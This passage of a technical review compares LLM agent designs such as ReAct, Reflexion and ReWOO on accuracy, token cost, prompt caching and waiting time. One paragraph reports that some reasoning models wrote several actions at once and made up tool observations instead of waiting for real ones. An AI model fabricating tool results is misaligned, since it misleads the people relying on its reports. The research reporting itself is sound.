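Reflexion also needs a model that can diagnose its own mistakes. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion. In WebShop, the reflections weren't useful, and ReAct with Reflexion showed no sign of improvement after four attempts at 100 shopping tasks, so Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment. They suggest that finding the right product takes more varied searches than the agent could come up with.

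Newer models also benefit from several attempts. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie et al., 2025) compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which produce a long passage of thinking before they respond, over up to five rounds of Reflexion. The stronger reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, came close to their best scores within one or two rounds, while ordinary models often needed four or five. GPT-4o's accuracy at revising a plan after an unexpected event rose from 34.6% with ReAct to 61.8% with Reflexion.

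Some of these gains probably come from the agent learning its score rather than from reflection. In one set of tasks, the agent only has to decide whether a request calls for a tool, and five of the eight models reached 100% with Reflexion. An agent that learns its first yes-or-no answer was wrong can switch to the other one with little reflection.

One model can also reflect on another model's attempts. Llama 3.1 70B produced correct plans for 50.9% of tasks when it reflected on its own attempts and 78.2% when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reflections. DeepSeek-R1's reflections did not help GPT-4o on the same tasks. It scored 34.5% with them, compared with 36.4% on its own.

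### Do the interleaved thoughts matter?

When Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from ReAct, accuracy fell. The thoughts therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't establish why. The model might benefit from reasoning about each new observation, or the examples with thoughts might simply contain more guidance.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations in ALFWorld by rewriting the two worked examples in the prompt while keeping the game and the loop the same. One version gathered all the thoughts in an example into a single passage at its start and changed phrases such as "now I find a spraybottle" to "once I find a spraybottle". Another replaced the useful thoughts with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also tried examples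 from a different type of task, such as examining an object when the agent had to put one somewhere.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The GPT-3.5 models attempted all 134 tasks, and the other two attempted 60.

| Model | Original ReAct examples | All thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
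| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Putting all the thoughts at the start raised the three GPT models' scores by 17 to 20 points. Claude 3 Opus lost 6.6 points, or only four tasks out of 60. The GPT models also did as well or better with examples that showed two actions failing and gave no hint of what to do next. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. They think the model mostly imitates examples that closely resemble its task.

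There is strong evidence that an agent's success depends on the examples it is given. When both examples came from another type of task, every model's success rate fell below 7%, although task types share up to 80% of their actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct completed 52% of the tasks that involved putting one object somewhere, but with the same examples it completed only 9% of those that involved putting two objects there. Changing names in the examples, such as "cabinet" to "cupboard", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6% but slightly raised GPT-3.5 Instruct's.

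The case against the thoughts themselves is weaker. Claude 3 Opus, the most successful of the four models with the original examples, lost almost half of its successes when placebo thoughts replaced the original ones, which suggests that it was using the content of the originals. The baselines are also strangely low. GPT-4 completed 23.3% of the tasks with the original examples, while Yao and colleagues had reported 78.4% for a GPT-3 model with their best set of prompts. If the original prompts suited these newer models badly, any change might have helped.

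However, the models' thoughts were often poor guides to action. The action right after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (2025) extended the experiments to WebShop and to more models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the same conclusions. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati also point out that moving the thoughts to the start is possible only because ALFWorld doesn't change by itself. In a changing environment, nobody could write all the guidance beforehand.

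In both versions of the study, the agent reads each observation before it chooses its next action, so neither version tests upfront planning. The results suggest that a model may not need to write a new thought after each observation, but not that it can do without the observation.

#### Acting without thoughts in newer models

Zhou and colleagues ran a more direct test. They removed the written thoughts from the ReAct format and compared two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives accuracy in per cent with thoughts and then without them.

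| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 → 76.4 | 70.9 → 78.2 | 27.3 → 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 → 83.6 | 70.9 → 87.3 | 30.9 → 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6 → 80.0 | 78.2 → 70.9 | 43.6 → 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.1 → 94.6 | 76.4 → 89.1 | 30.9 → 43.6 |

Removing the thoughts raised accuracy in seven of the 12 comparisons. Each score rests on only 55 tasks, so a change of 3.6 points is two tasks and means very little. Among the larger changes, both ordinary models did worse in ALFWorld without thoughts, as PaLM had in 2022, though their scores fell far less than PaLM's. In WebShop, three of the four models did better without thoughts, the opposite of the original result. Zhou and colleagues suggest that quick decisions work well for shopping, while finding objects in a house requires the agent to keep track of subgoals.

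Reasoning models have learned to think before they respond, so deleting the ReAct thoughts doesn't test how they act without reasoning. Writing out a ReAct thought as well may add little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better without ReAct thoughts in all three environments, though DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse in all three.

A model that reasons at length can also fail to use its tools properly. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models often wrote several future actions at once and made up the observations instead of waiting for real ones. In effect, such a model abandons interleaved planning and uses its guesses in place of real results. On a test of calling tools with the right inputs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.2% and GPT-4o scored 89.2%. Zhou and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's low score to its tendency to make up data when no real result was available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.5% on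 the same test, so the problem doesn't affect all reasoning models.

### Models trained to think between calls

ReAct prompts a model to write thoughts by showing it examples, but this worked badly for small models. When Yao and colleagues tried four prompting methods on versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct came last on HotpotQA. ReAct came first after they fine-tuned the models on 3,000 of its successful runs. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model also beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

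Developers now build this behaviour into the model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from the AI company MiniMax, describes models designed for *interleaved thinking*, in which the model alternates between thinking and tool calls within one task, much as in ReAct. After each step, the harness adds the model's complete output, including its thinking, to the history so the model can read its earlier reasoning before the next call.

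In such a system, the model may not think before a call, or the harness may delete its thinking before later calls.

#### Removing the thinking before a call

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tests a harness with and without a scratchpad for reasoning. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The harness divides the work among agents with different roles, one of which has a "think" tool that serves as the scratchpad. Removing this tool lowered the share of puzzles solved within two tries from 57.50% to 51.75%, but also cut the cost by 32%.

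Removing the scratchpad reduced performance by more than chance would easily explain. Even without it, the system did much better than plain chain-of-thought, which solved 30.00%. Most of the benefit came from dividing up the work and running code to check the answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the scratchpad helped because it was separate from the rest of the output or because it let the model write more.

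Developers often train an agent first on demonstrations of tool use and then with reinforcement learning. *PRIOR* (2026) found that cutting intermediate reasoning steps out of the demonstrations made the model less accurate after reinforcement learning, even when the total amount of reasoning before calls was about the same.

The amount of reasoning before each call also mattered more than the total. A long demonstration can contain plenty of reasoning but little that justifies any single call. Models trained on the better-selected demonstrations more often chose suitable tools and inputs, and more often interpreted the results of their code correctly. Having tools provided a modest overall benefit, adding an average of 1.18 percentage points across five benchmarks to the accuracy of the model trained on the selected demonstrations.

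#### Deleting earlier thinking

MiniMax tested what happens when the harness removes old thinking from the history before each new call. It evidently found that keeping the old thinking helped, most of all on long tasks such as software engineering and in-depth web research. The key sentence in its report is badly worded and, read literally, means that removing the thinking helped, but MiniMax goes on to treat the result as evidence for interleaved thinking.

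*DeepTool* (2026) reports the same pattern for another model that thinks between tool calls. On all seven benchmarks, the model did better when it kept its earlier thinking than when it kept only the tool outputs. Without the earlier thinking, it repeated its reasoning, and its errors built up over a task. Earlier thoughts contain hypotheses, constraints and partial conclusions that the tool outputs may not show.

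These results seem to favour keeping everything, but Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, got better results by deleting most of it. Their agent used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 long tasks in programming, office work, security and web use. After each step, the harness split the latest thinking into blocks, roughly paragraphs, and a second model measured how predictable each block was. The measure is entropy:

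h = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the second model gives to v as the next token, and the sum covers every possible token. If the second model gives nearly all the probability to one token, h is close to zero. A block's score is the average of h over its tokens. The harness deleted the 80% of blocks with the lowest scores and kept every action, tool call and observation. The average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent used fewer tokens.

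A gain of 0.019 is small, and the harness kept the least predictable fifth of the thinking, which may have included the most useful parts. MiniMax and DeepTool removed all of the thinking. Their models may also have come to rely on earlier thinking, which their design keeps available, so that removing it puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

Wang and colleagues propose the further explanation that a thought matters as long as nothing else records what the agent worked out. In the example at the start of this section, the thought "The owner is Meta" can be deleted because the Instagram page in the history gives the same information. If an agent has compared ten suppliers in its thinking and settled on three, deleting that thinking means it has to repeat the comparison, unless it has already saved the shortlist to a file.

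They tested this by checking how often the agent later repeated a derivation, reasoned further or changed its plan. It did so in 67.3% of cases when a conclusion existed only in its thinking, and in 36.2% when it had already recorded the conclusion elsewhere. This comparison alone doesn't prove the explanation, since the first kind of case may come from harder moments in a task, but controlled tests were consistent with it. Deleting the latest reasoning lowered the agent's score, while deleting reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to disk left the final score unchanged. When Wang and colleagues instead hid an observation the agent had already received, the agent took an extra step to get the same information again.

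## What each design costs in tokens and time

As Xu and colleagues point out, commercial models are *stateless*, meaning that nothing carries over from one request to the next, so an interleaved agent has to resend its growing history with every call. Providers charge by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more for each *output token*, which the model writes, than for each *input token*, which it reads.

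### Counting the input tokens

Xu and colleagues derive the number of input tokens for each design. Let C be the length of the instructions, including the tool descriptions, S the length of the worked examples and Q the length of the question. Step j of an interleaved agent adds a thought, an action and an observation, with lengths Tⱼ, Aⱼ and Oⱼ. Over k steps, the model reads

k(C + S + Q) + Σ (k − j)(Tⱼ + Aⱼ + Oⱼ)

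where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. The first part is the opening prompt, which the model reads at every step. The sum is the history. The model reads the first step's text at each of the k − 1 later steps, the second step's text at k − 2 of them, and so on. The last step produces the answer, so nothing has to reread it.

ReWOO's Planner reads the instructions, examples and question once. Its Solver reads its own instructions, the question again, and each plan line Pⱼ with the evidence Eⱼ that the tool returned. If both sets of instructions have length C, the total is about

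2Q + 2C + S + Σ (Pⱼ + Eⱼ)

where j now runs from 1 to k.

This rough comparison assumes 500 tokens of instructions, 1,500 of examples, a 50-token question and 300 tokens per step in both designs. The interleaved agent reads 13,250 tokens over five steps and 98,000 over 20, while ReWOO reads 4,100 and 8,600. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore roughly doubles ReWOO's total but increases the interleaved agent's more than sevenfold. Each step the interleaved agent takes lengthens every later prompt, so the total history it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. That history accounts for 3,000 of the 13,250 tokens at five steps and 57,000 of the 98,000 at 20.

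The opening prompt can also be much longer than in this example. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request. An interleaved agent would process these tool descriptions at every step, for a total of about 132,000 tokens over 20 steps, while a ReWOO Planner would process them once.

Rereading the history takes energy as well as money. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) found that carrying the history raised the energy use of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by 32.8% at six steps.

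### What prompt caching changes

In the 2023 formula, a token costs the same every time the model reads it, but this is no longer true with *prompt caching*. The provider can store the intermediate results that the model computes for each token in a prompt. If a later request opens with exactly the same text, the provider reuses those results and charges less for that part. This suits an interleaved agent well, because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds a step at the end.

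Suppose rereading a token costs a tenth of the normal price. Over 20 steps, the agent reads 7,750 tokens for the first time: the opening 2,050 and then 300 in each of the other 19 steps. It rereads the other 90,250, which cost as much as 9,025 new tokens. The total is equivalent to 16,775 full-price tokens, so the agent costs about twice as much as ReWOO instead of about 11 times as much.

| Steps | Interleaved, no caching | Interleaved, rereading at a tenth of the price | ReWOO, no caching |
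|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13,250 | 4,250 | 4,100 |
| 20 | 98,000 | 16,775 | 8,600 |
| 100 | 1,690,000 | 197,575 | 32,600 |

On a five-step task, planning in full and planning step by step cost almost the same. The gap still widens on longer tasks, because caching makes each reread token cheaper but doesn't slow the growth in the number of tokens reread.

The discount varies between models. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens from Anthropic's page and OpenAI's price list, as of late September and early October 2026.

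| Model | New input | Storing input in the cache | Reading from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 12.50 | 0.25 | 50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 12.50 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The calculation above leaves out the 25% extra that both companies charge to store text. (Anthropic's charge covers five minutes of storage, and storing text for an hour costs double the input price.) With the 25% added, the 20-step agent costs the equivalent of about 18,700 tokens if rereading stored text costs a tenth of the input price. The figure is 14,200 on Claude Opus 5.5, where rereading costs a twentieth, and about 11,900 on Claude Fable 5.1, where it costs a fortieth. The Fable 5.1 figure is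 only 1.4 times ReWOO's.

#### How much of the discount agents get

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured how much caching saves in *Don't Break the Cache*, using agents that answered research questions by searching the web. Compared with prompts whose opening changed every time, caching cut costs by about 80% for GPT-5.2, 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% to 48% for GPT-4o, and 28% to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the saving came from the agents' 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions, so an agent with a short prompt might save less.

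A very short prompt may get no discount. Lumer and colleagues report that providers typically cache only prompts above a minimum of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. With a minimum of 4,096, the 20-step agent in the example would pay full price for its first eight calls, and its total would be about 35,400, four times ReWOO's.

The opening text also has to match exactly. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 120 caching mistakes that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 108 cases, the mistake caused no error and the agent worked normally, so developers could detect the problem only from the bill and the waiting time. In PrivateGPT, another application they describe, the instructions began with the current time to a fraction of a second. No two prompts started the same way, so the cache never helped. The developer fixed this by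 giving only the date.

Trimming an agent's history can have the same effect. The agent OpenClaw removed old images from the conversation after three turns, and the provider then had to reprocess the text that followed each removed image. The harness that deleted most of DeepSeek V4 Flash's reasoning should cause much less reprocessing, because it trimmed each step as soon as the step ended, when little text followed it.

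*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers' daily use of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In the median step, the agent read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. The cache supplied 95.7% of all input tokens, and most misses came when a developer took so long to reply that the stored text had expired. Reading from the cache still made up 59.5% of the cost, while new input made up 29.2% and output 11.2%.

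Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found a similar pattern when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Cached reading was the largest cost in every phase. Sessions this long can also incur surcharges. OpenAI charges twice as much for new and cached input when a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* page. Anthropic has no such surcharge for its recent models.

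### What the model writes

For every model in the price table, an output token costs five times as much as a new input token. If the model does little reasoning, including output tokens brings the two designs closer in cost, since the model writes each tool call once either way. Suppose it writes 100 of the 300 tokens in each step. Twenty steps then contain 2,000 output tokens, which cost as much as 10,000 new input tokens. Adding this to both totals gives the equivalent of 26,775 new input tokens for the cached interleaved agent and 18,600 for ReWOO, a ratio of about 1.4.

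Reasoning models can widen the gap again, because an interleaved agent may reason before every call. Codex wrote an average of about 170 reasoning tokens per step in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. Over 20 steps, that is about 3,400 tokens, which cost as much as 17,000 input tokens. This is slightly more than the total cost of new and cached input in the example. If the harness keeps the reasoning in the history, as MiniMax's does, the model also has to process it again on later calls.

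An upfront planner reasons before it writes the plan and perhaps again before it answers. This doesn't necessarily save tokens or time, because the planner has to think through the whole task at once and may do so at length. In Bai and colleagues' study, output tokens were relatively high only in the opening phase, when the agent did most of its planning.

### Splitting the work into separate calls

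ReWOO's low token total depends on tools that don't use a language model. In Xu and colleagues' measurements, which included the tokens used by the LLM tool, ReWOO still used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average. But their formula leaves out the tool's tokens, which can make ReWOO use more tokens than ReAct when every planned subtask becomes a model call.

If a language model carries out each step in the five-step example, the input to each call is 500 tokens of instructions, plus the question and the results of the earlier steps. The five calls add 5,750 input tokens, which brings the total from 4,100 to 9,850, more than twice the 4,250 for an interleaved agent with caching. Caching can remove only part of the difference, because these prompts are short and don't start with the same text as the Planner's. If a subtask needs several tool calls, its worker becomes an interleaved agent with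 its own growing history.

Separate calls let a developer use a cheaper model for some of the work. In the 20-step example, ReWOO's Planner reads 2,050 tokens and its Solver reads 6,550. If GPT-6 Astra writes the plan and GPT-6 Sol, at a fifth of the price, writes the answer, the input costs as much as 3,360 Astra tokens instead of 8,600. Input for a cached interleaved agent that uses Astra throughout costs about five times as much as it does with this split.

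*KAIJU* (2026) describes a system that divides the work this way. GPT-4.1 writes a dependency graph, and the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini reviews and combines the results. A harness could also switch models between a ReAct agent's steps, but the new model would have to process the whole history because it couldn't use the old model's cached results. *KAIJU* therefore goes a little too far in claiming that a ReAct agent can't hand over its intermediate stages because reasoning and execution share one conversation.

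It isn't obvious which part should go to the cheaper model. *KAIJU* uses it for the stages after execution, while Xu and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters for planning and a larger one for the answer. Either way, the saving is worthwhile only if the cheaper model does its part well enough.

#### Replanning and starting again

A replanner loses some of ReWOO's token saving each time it calls the model again. Suppose the planner in the 20-step example replans after steps 5, 10 and 15, and reads the full record each time. This adds 15,150 input tokens, bringing the total to 23,750. If the planner can read the earlier text from the cache, the total falls to about 14,200, not far below the interleaved agent's 16,775.

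The planner also has to write more, because the three new plans add 15, 10 and 5 lines to the original 20, making 50 lines to complete 20 steps. If each line takes 50 tokens, the 30 extra lines cost as much as 7,500 input tokens. That would make replanning more expensive than interleaving, unless the interleaved agent writes longer thoughts. *FAME* (2026) reports the same problem in one of its tests of LLMCompiler, where poor plans led to failed steps and new plans, raising both token use and waiting time.

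Reflexion is even more expensive because each new attempt repeats the work. With caching, three attempts of 20 steps would cost as much as roughly 50,000 input tokens, not counting the reflections. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tested caching on a simpler kind of revision, in which a model reconsidered its answer to a database question. Over three rounds, caching cut the cost by up to 28% but saved hardly any time.

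An agent can also store an upfront plan and reuse it on similar tasks, as *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) does. Unlike prompt caching, which saves the provider from processing the same text again, this saves the model from planning from scratch. On one workload, reusing plans cut the total waiting time by 27%, and creating and looking up the stored plans accounted for about 1% of the cost.

### Waiting time

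Token counts are a poor guide to how long an agent takes. *Timely Machine* (2026) breaks the total into the time the model spends generating text and the time the tools take to respond:

total time = Σ (generation timeᵢ + tool timeᵢ)

This formula describes an agent that does one thing at a time. An upfront planner can shorten both parts, because it calls the model less often and can run independent steps in parallel.

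Suppose a model takes three seconds to start replying, close to the 3.1 seconds that Zhu and colleagues estimate for Codex, and one more second to write each tool call or the final answer. Each tool takes two seconds to run. For the question about Google and Instagram's parent company, an interleaved agent makes five model calls, four to choose tools and one to answer, and takes 28 seconds. An upfront planner makes two model calls, and the longest chain in its graph has three tool calls, so it takes 17 seconds. Nine of the 11 seconds saved come from waiting less often for the model to start, and only two from running the Google and Instagram lookups at the same time.

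Running steps in parallel matters more when tools are slower. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the median step took 4.9 seconds of generation and 0.1 seconds of tool time. But the 4% of calls that lasted over a minute made up 85% of tool time, and tools accounted for about 60% of the agents' total response time. Calling the model less often would speed up a typical step, while parallel execution would help most if the slow calls could overlap.

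Prompt caching can shorten each wait for the model, but it doesn't reduce the number of waits. Lumer and colleagues found that the best caching method for each model cut the time before it started replying by 6% to 31%. But caching the whole conversation made GPT-4o take 8.8% longer to start replying, probably because storing new tool results took more time than reusing old text saved.

An interleaved agent can also run steps in parallel, as with OpenAI's parallel function calling. *W&D* (2026) studies research agents that do this, which reduces both model calls and waiting. If the agent in the example made 20 tool calls in five rounds of four and then answered, it would read 30,300 tokens without caching. With rereading at a tenth of the price, those tokens would cost as much as 10,275 at full price, close to ReWOO's 8,600.

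*Gaia2* (2026) compared this approach with ordinary ReAct on simulated tasks and found that it substantially reduced waiting time and token use. In one comparison, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort finished 435 seconds sooner on average. But tasks with deadlines remained difficult, which *Gaia2* attributes mainly to the models' limited ability to reason and plan around time.

The agent also has to know which calls are independent. In tests of a model with 4 billion parameters, *ParaAgent* (2026) found that making calls in parallel regardless of dependencies worked no better than serial ReAct. A version that used a dependency graph to run only independent calls together did better.

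### When extra structure pays for itself

Planning, checking and revising take tokens that the model could have used for the answer. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) looked for the token budget at which these steps become worthwhile. They tested GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 questions about company finances, each requiring at least two calculations from tables and text.

One system used the question as a search query and answered in a single model call. The other began with a planning call that wrote the search queries. It then drafted an answer and checked the draft's sources, arithmetic and units without access to the correct answer. With larger budgets, it could search more widely, write several drafts and repair those that failed the checks.

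Both systems ran under 14 budgets, from 250 to 42,000 *output-equivalent tokens*. In this unit, an output token counts as 1 and an input token as 0.17, the ratio of the input price to the output price. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under four of the budgets.

| Budget | Single call | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 18.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,500 | 20.6 | 24 |
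| 42,000 | about 40 | about 44 |

The crossover lies between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. At 1,000, the planning call used up the budget, so the system almost never started drafting an answer. At 1,500, there was room for both calls. The threshold therefore mostly reflects how many tokens the two calls use with these prompts, and a system that could skip planning when its budget was small would avoid the loss.

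At 1,500 tokens, the system could write only one draft and had no budget for repairs, so checking could reject a wrong answer but not replace it. The gain of over three points must therefore have come largely from better search queries, which the model planned before it had seen any evidence. From 1,500 tokens up, the advantage stayed between 3 and 5 points, although Nolasque and colleagues describe it as compounding with the budget. They tested only one model on one kind of question, and neither system was an interleaved agent. They recorded waiting time but did not analyse it.

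Similarly, planning saves time only when the task is long enough. *KAIJU* found that planning added overhead to simple queries, but that its dependency graphs became faster than ReAct as queries grew more complex. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several agent set-ups on software development tasks and found that more complex set-ups generally had longer waiting times, though the increase depended on the task.

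Using more tokens doesn't reliably improve the same agent's results. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each software problem and ranked each model's runs by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents more often viewed and edited the same files again.

Token use is hard to predict. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their token use before starting, the estimates were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was never above 0.39. An upfront plan at least shows how many tool calls it contains before the first one runs, but not how much text they will return.

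## Which design is more accurate

When a model can foresee the steps a question requires, planning in full before acting mostly gives answers as good as planning step by step, as long as the planner can write a new plan when a step fails. Some of the gaps that early comparisons found between the two designs came from limits that newer models no longer have.

### ReWOO and ReAct on GPT-3.5

Xu and colleagues ran ReWOO and ReAct on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same tools and example questions. They also tested the model without tools, asking either for the answer alone or for chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference, so "CA." would match "California".

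The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average number of tokens per question. Xu and colleagues wrote SOTUQA, a set of questions about the 2023 State of the Union address, to test agents on recent information.

| Question set | Answer only | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | ReWOO | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.8 | 41.6 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
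| TriviaQA | 80.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K | 26.8 | 67.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA | 64.6 | 56.0 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| PhysicsQuestions | 52.8 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| SportsUnderstanding | 68.0 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |
| SOTUQA | 52.7 | 60.8 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 1,840 | 1,049 |

ReWOO beat ReAct on all seven datasets, and on HotpotQA it used about a fifth of the tokens. But most of the margins were small. On HotpotQA, ReWOO led by 16 questions in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance, and ReAct led 32.2% to 30.4% when an answer had to match the reference exactly. On the 53 physics questions, ReWOO led by one question.

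Xu and colleagues report an "absolute" accuracy gain of 4.4% across the six public datasets, but this looks like a relative gain. The average gain in their results is 2.6 percentage points, and nearly half of that comes from TriviaQA.

TriviaQA is also where both agents did worst compared with using no agent. GPT-3.5 answered 80.6% of the questions correctly without tools, but only 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with ReAct. Xu and colleagues suspected that unnecessary tools were the cause, so they added tools one at a time on HotpotQA, and accuracy generally fell in both designs. They then read 20 cases in which ReWOO succeeded with two tools but failed with seven. In 17 of them it had misused a tool, for example by searching the restaurant site Yelp for a celebrity. Extra tools can't fully explain the TriviaQA results, because the agents there had only Wikipedia and the LLM tool. More likely,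 the retrieved text led the model to wrong answers on questions it could answer correctly without tools.

#### Why each method failed

Xu and colleagues were surprised that a planner with no observations could beat one that had them. To find out why, they labelled 100 HotpotQA failures from each method, allowing more than one label per failure.

| Cause | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that misled or left the question | 76 | 51 |
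| Wikipedia returned nothing relevant | 20 | 29 |
| Ran out of the 4,096-token limit | 18 | 0 |
| Sound evidence, wrong conclusion | 3 | 11 |
| Ambiguous question or faulty reference answer | 17 | 17 |

After a bad result, ReAct often switched back and forth between tools until it reached GPT-3.5's context limit. ReWOO can't loop this way because its list of calls is fixed. But its Solver, which runs at the end, sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

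The token limit alone could account for ReWOO's lead. ReAct failed 592 of the 1,000 questions, so if the sample is representative, about 107 of those runs hit the limit. If ReAct had answered one in six of them correctly with more space, it would have overtaken ReWOO. Current models can read far more than 4,096 tokens, so this cause of failure has largely disappeared, though looping remains.

#### When every tool fails

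Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found." for every call on HotpotQA. ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReAct used 851 more tokens per question than with working tools, and ReWOO used 111 fewer.

The ReWOO paper correctly concludes that ReWOO is relatively robust to tool failure. Its Solver has to write an answer whatever the tools return, and sometimes answers from memory, while the ReAct agent can keep searching for evidence that the tools will not return. A developer could give a ReAct agent the same protection by making it answer after a fixed number of steps, and Yao and colleagues had already done something similar in 2022 with their majority-vote fallback. ReWOO also did not do well in absolute terms when its tools failed, since the same model scored 37.8% when it answered directly.

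Every tool in this test is broken, so the agent also has no working alternative to switch to. Interleaving should help when one tool fails and another would work, but this test doesn't include that case.

### Splitting up a problem without tools

*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the designs on GPT-4o-mini without tools. In its version of ReAct, the model writes a thought and a subtask, carries out the subtask itself, and then chooses the next one. In Plan-and-Execute, one model call lists all the subtasks and a separate call carries out each one, with the earlier results in its prompt. In a variant of Plan-and-Execute, the plan is a dependency graph of subtasks.

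The only observations in this study are the model's own earlier answers. The study therefore tests how best to break up a problem, not how to deal with information from outside. Even the HotpotQA questions came with the relevant Wikipedia text, so the model had to read it but not search for it.

The table gives scores averaged over five runs, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The MATH scores cover 617 of the hardest competition problems in that set. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs, and in Trivia Creative Writing, it writes a story that must include the answers to five or ten trivia questions.

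| Task | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute, list | Plan-and-Execute, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5 (396) | 91.6 (2,700) | 92.5 (2,443) | 90.8 (1,943) |
| MATH | 50.1 (890) | 44.7 (5,866) | 52.1 (10,521) | 48.0 (4,330) |
| HumanEval | 86.2 (725) | 89.9 (3,422) | 82.5 (7,887) | 84.3 (3,857) |
| Creative Writing, 5 answers | 49.6 (591) | 61.5 (3,552) | 62.5 (8,630) | 64.3 (3,432) |
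| Creative Writing, 10 answers | 51.3 (816) | 62.7 (4,966) | 54.3 (18,784) | 63.9 (6,596) |
| HotpotQA | 63.2 (1,467) | 53.3 (5,181) | 63.0 (8,255) | 65.2 (6,600) |

Interleaving was best for writing programs. Planning first was best on MATH and on HotpotQA, where ReAct scored 10 to 12 points lower than both planners. Liu and colleagues suggest that code improves through repeated revision, while solving a maths problem takes steady reasoning from start to finish.

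The result for code is not robust, however. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 50 open-ended questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet marking the answers out of 10, plain chain-of-thought beat ReAct on coding by 6.76 to 6.35. They attribute this to ReAct being unable to run its code, but ReAct won on HumanEval, where it couldn't run its code either.

#### A plan that costs more than ReAct

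In this study, the list version of Plan-and-Execute used more tokens than ReAct on every task except GSM8K. On MATH, it used about 12 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought and scored two points higher. On the ten-answer writing task, it used 23 times as many and still scored well below ReAct.

Here every subtask needs another model call, so ReWOO's saving disappears. The saving is similarly lost when an agent writes a plan and then follows it one step at a time. In tests on airline and retail tasks, *Prefix Executability* (2026) found that adding a planner and a plan-checker to ReAct with GPT-5.4 raised token use by about 14% and waiting time by about 46%. With GPT-4.1, token use rose by 27% and waiting time by 20%.

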